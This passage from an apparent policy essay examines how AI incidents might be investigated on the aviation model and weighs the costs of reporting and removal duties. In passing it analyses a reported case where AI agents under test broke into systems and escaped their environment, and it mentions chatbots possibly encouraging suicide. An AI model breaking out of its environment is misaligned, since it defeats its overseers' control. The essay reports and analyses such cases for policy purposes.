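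Britain's Automated Vehicles Act creates a similar arrangement. Government inspectors will investigate incidents involving self-driving cars to reduce future risk, not to establish blame or liability. In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a broader independent board, modeled partly on the NTSB, to review and investigate important algorithms.

The method that Ezell and colleagues propose for AI agents draws on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which aviation investigators use to sort causes into four levels. The lowest level is unsafe acts, such as a pilot's error. The next three are the conditions that made those acts likely, poor supervision, and decisions by the organisation. In the Hugging Face attack, the unsafe acts would be the agents' decisions to break in. The conditions would include tasks that could not be solved as intended and an environment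 that agents could escape. The June advice to let the test continue would count as poor supervision. The organisational level would include the choice not to run monitoring software and the failure to tell the leaders handling the July incident about the message board. The analysis would produce a list of things to fix at every level, without assigning percentages of fault.

This approach partly answers the worry that an investigation into why a model misbehaved will excuse its maker, because investigators must also examine managers' decisions. But it depends on evidence that AI companies do not have to share. In aviation, the law requires aircraft to carry flight recorders, and the NTSB can subpoena evidence. METR's review of OpenAI's agents also aimed to understand behaviour without assigning liability, but OpenAI chose the period the review covered. Sidhu and colleagues add that AI has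 no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses, unlike the most dangerous industries.

Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades it has used this model, but better engines, navigation and training also helped, so it is unclear how much shared investigation contributed. Aviation also has few manufacturers, rare accidents and one main regulator in each country. An investigation board for AI would have to choose which of thousands of incidents to investigate across many industries, and it would need to give companies some legal protection in return for candour. That protection could keep victims from getting evidence they need in court.

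### What these duties cost

The less evidence of causation a reporting rule requires, the more irrelevant reports it produces. NHTSA had to set aside about half of the crashes it examined in its second Autopilot inquiry. Limiting reports to crashes within 30 seconds of driver-assistance use keeps this problem manageable, because few of those crashes are coincidental. The same approach would fail for chatbots. ChatGPT has so many users that a large number would die by suicide each week even if the product had no effect. If OpenAI had to report every such death, it would be hard to find the cases in which the chatbot had encouraged the suicide.

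Reports can also mislead people about which company is most dangerous. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in NHTSA's first published data, which covered July 2021 to mid-May 2022, but NHTSA warned against using these figures to compare manufacturers. Tesla's cars send crash data back automatically, while some other carmakers learn of crashes only when a customer complains. A company that monitors badly therefore reports less, and if its duty to report begins only when it learns of a crash, it has a reason to keep monitoring badly. The problem extends beyond cars. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, made 38.3% of all incident reports. Companies also sometimes fail to report incidents they know about, or report them late, as Tesla did with a fatal crash.

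Removal duties similarly encourage platforms to act too often. A platform that ignores a valid request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act risks a penalty, but one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from liability. The law gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. Digital rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation warn that people will use false requests to suppress lawful images, including news photographs. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against intimate image abuse and supports criminal penalties for it, objected to the removal provision for this reason.

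Some duties fall on companies that can do little about the harm. The employer in the recruitment example would have to document a system whose training data it has never seen, and the original provider does not have to help if its terms forbid that use. The employer can still decide not to use a chatbot for hiring, and the rule may be worthwhile if it makes employers consider that choice carefully. But it would do nothing to reduce bias in the chatbot. Large companies can handle such duties more easily than small ones, so a rule meant to clarify responsibility could also push small integrators out of the market.

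Naming one responsible party can make the others less careful. A person in a self-driving car who cannot be prosecuted for how it drives has less reason to watch the road, although such cars are meant to make watching unnecessary. An AI laboratory that can hand over the provider's duties with a sentence in its terms of use has less reason to make its model safe for recruitment. If regulators concentrate on platforms that host deepfakes, people who make them may conclude that they risk only having the picture removed.

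Legislators can limit this effect by making the duty provisional. Under a British law of 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first. It can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The victim does not have to wait for the dispute to end, and the manufacturer still has a financial reason to prevent the next crash. This works because drivers in Britain must carry insurance. Most companies that use AI agents do not have to, so legislators would need to require it before they could copy the arrangement.
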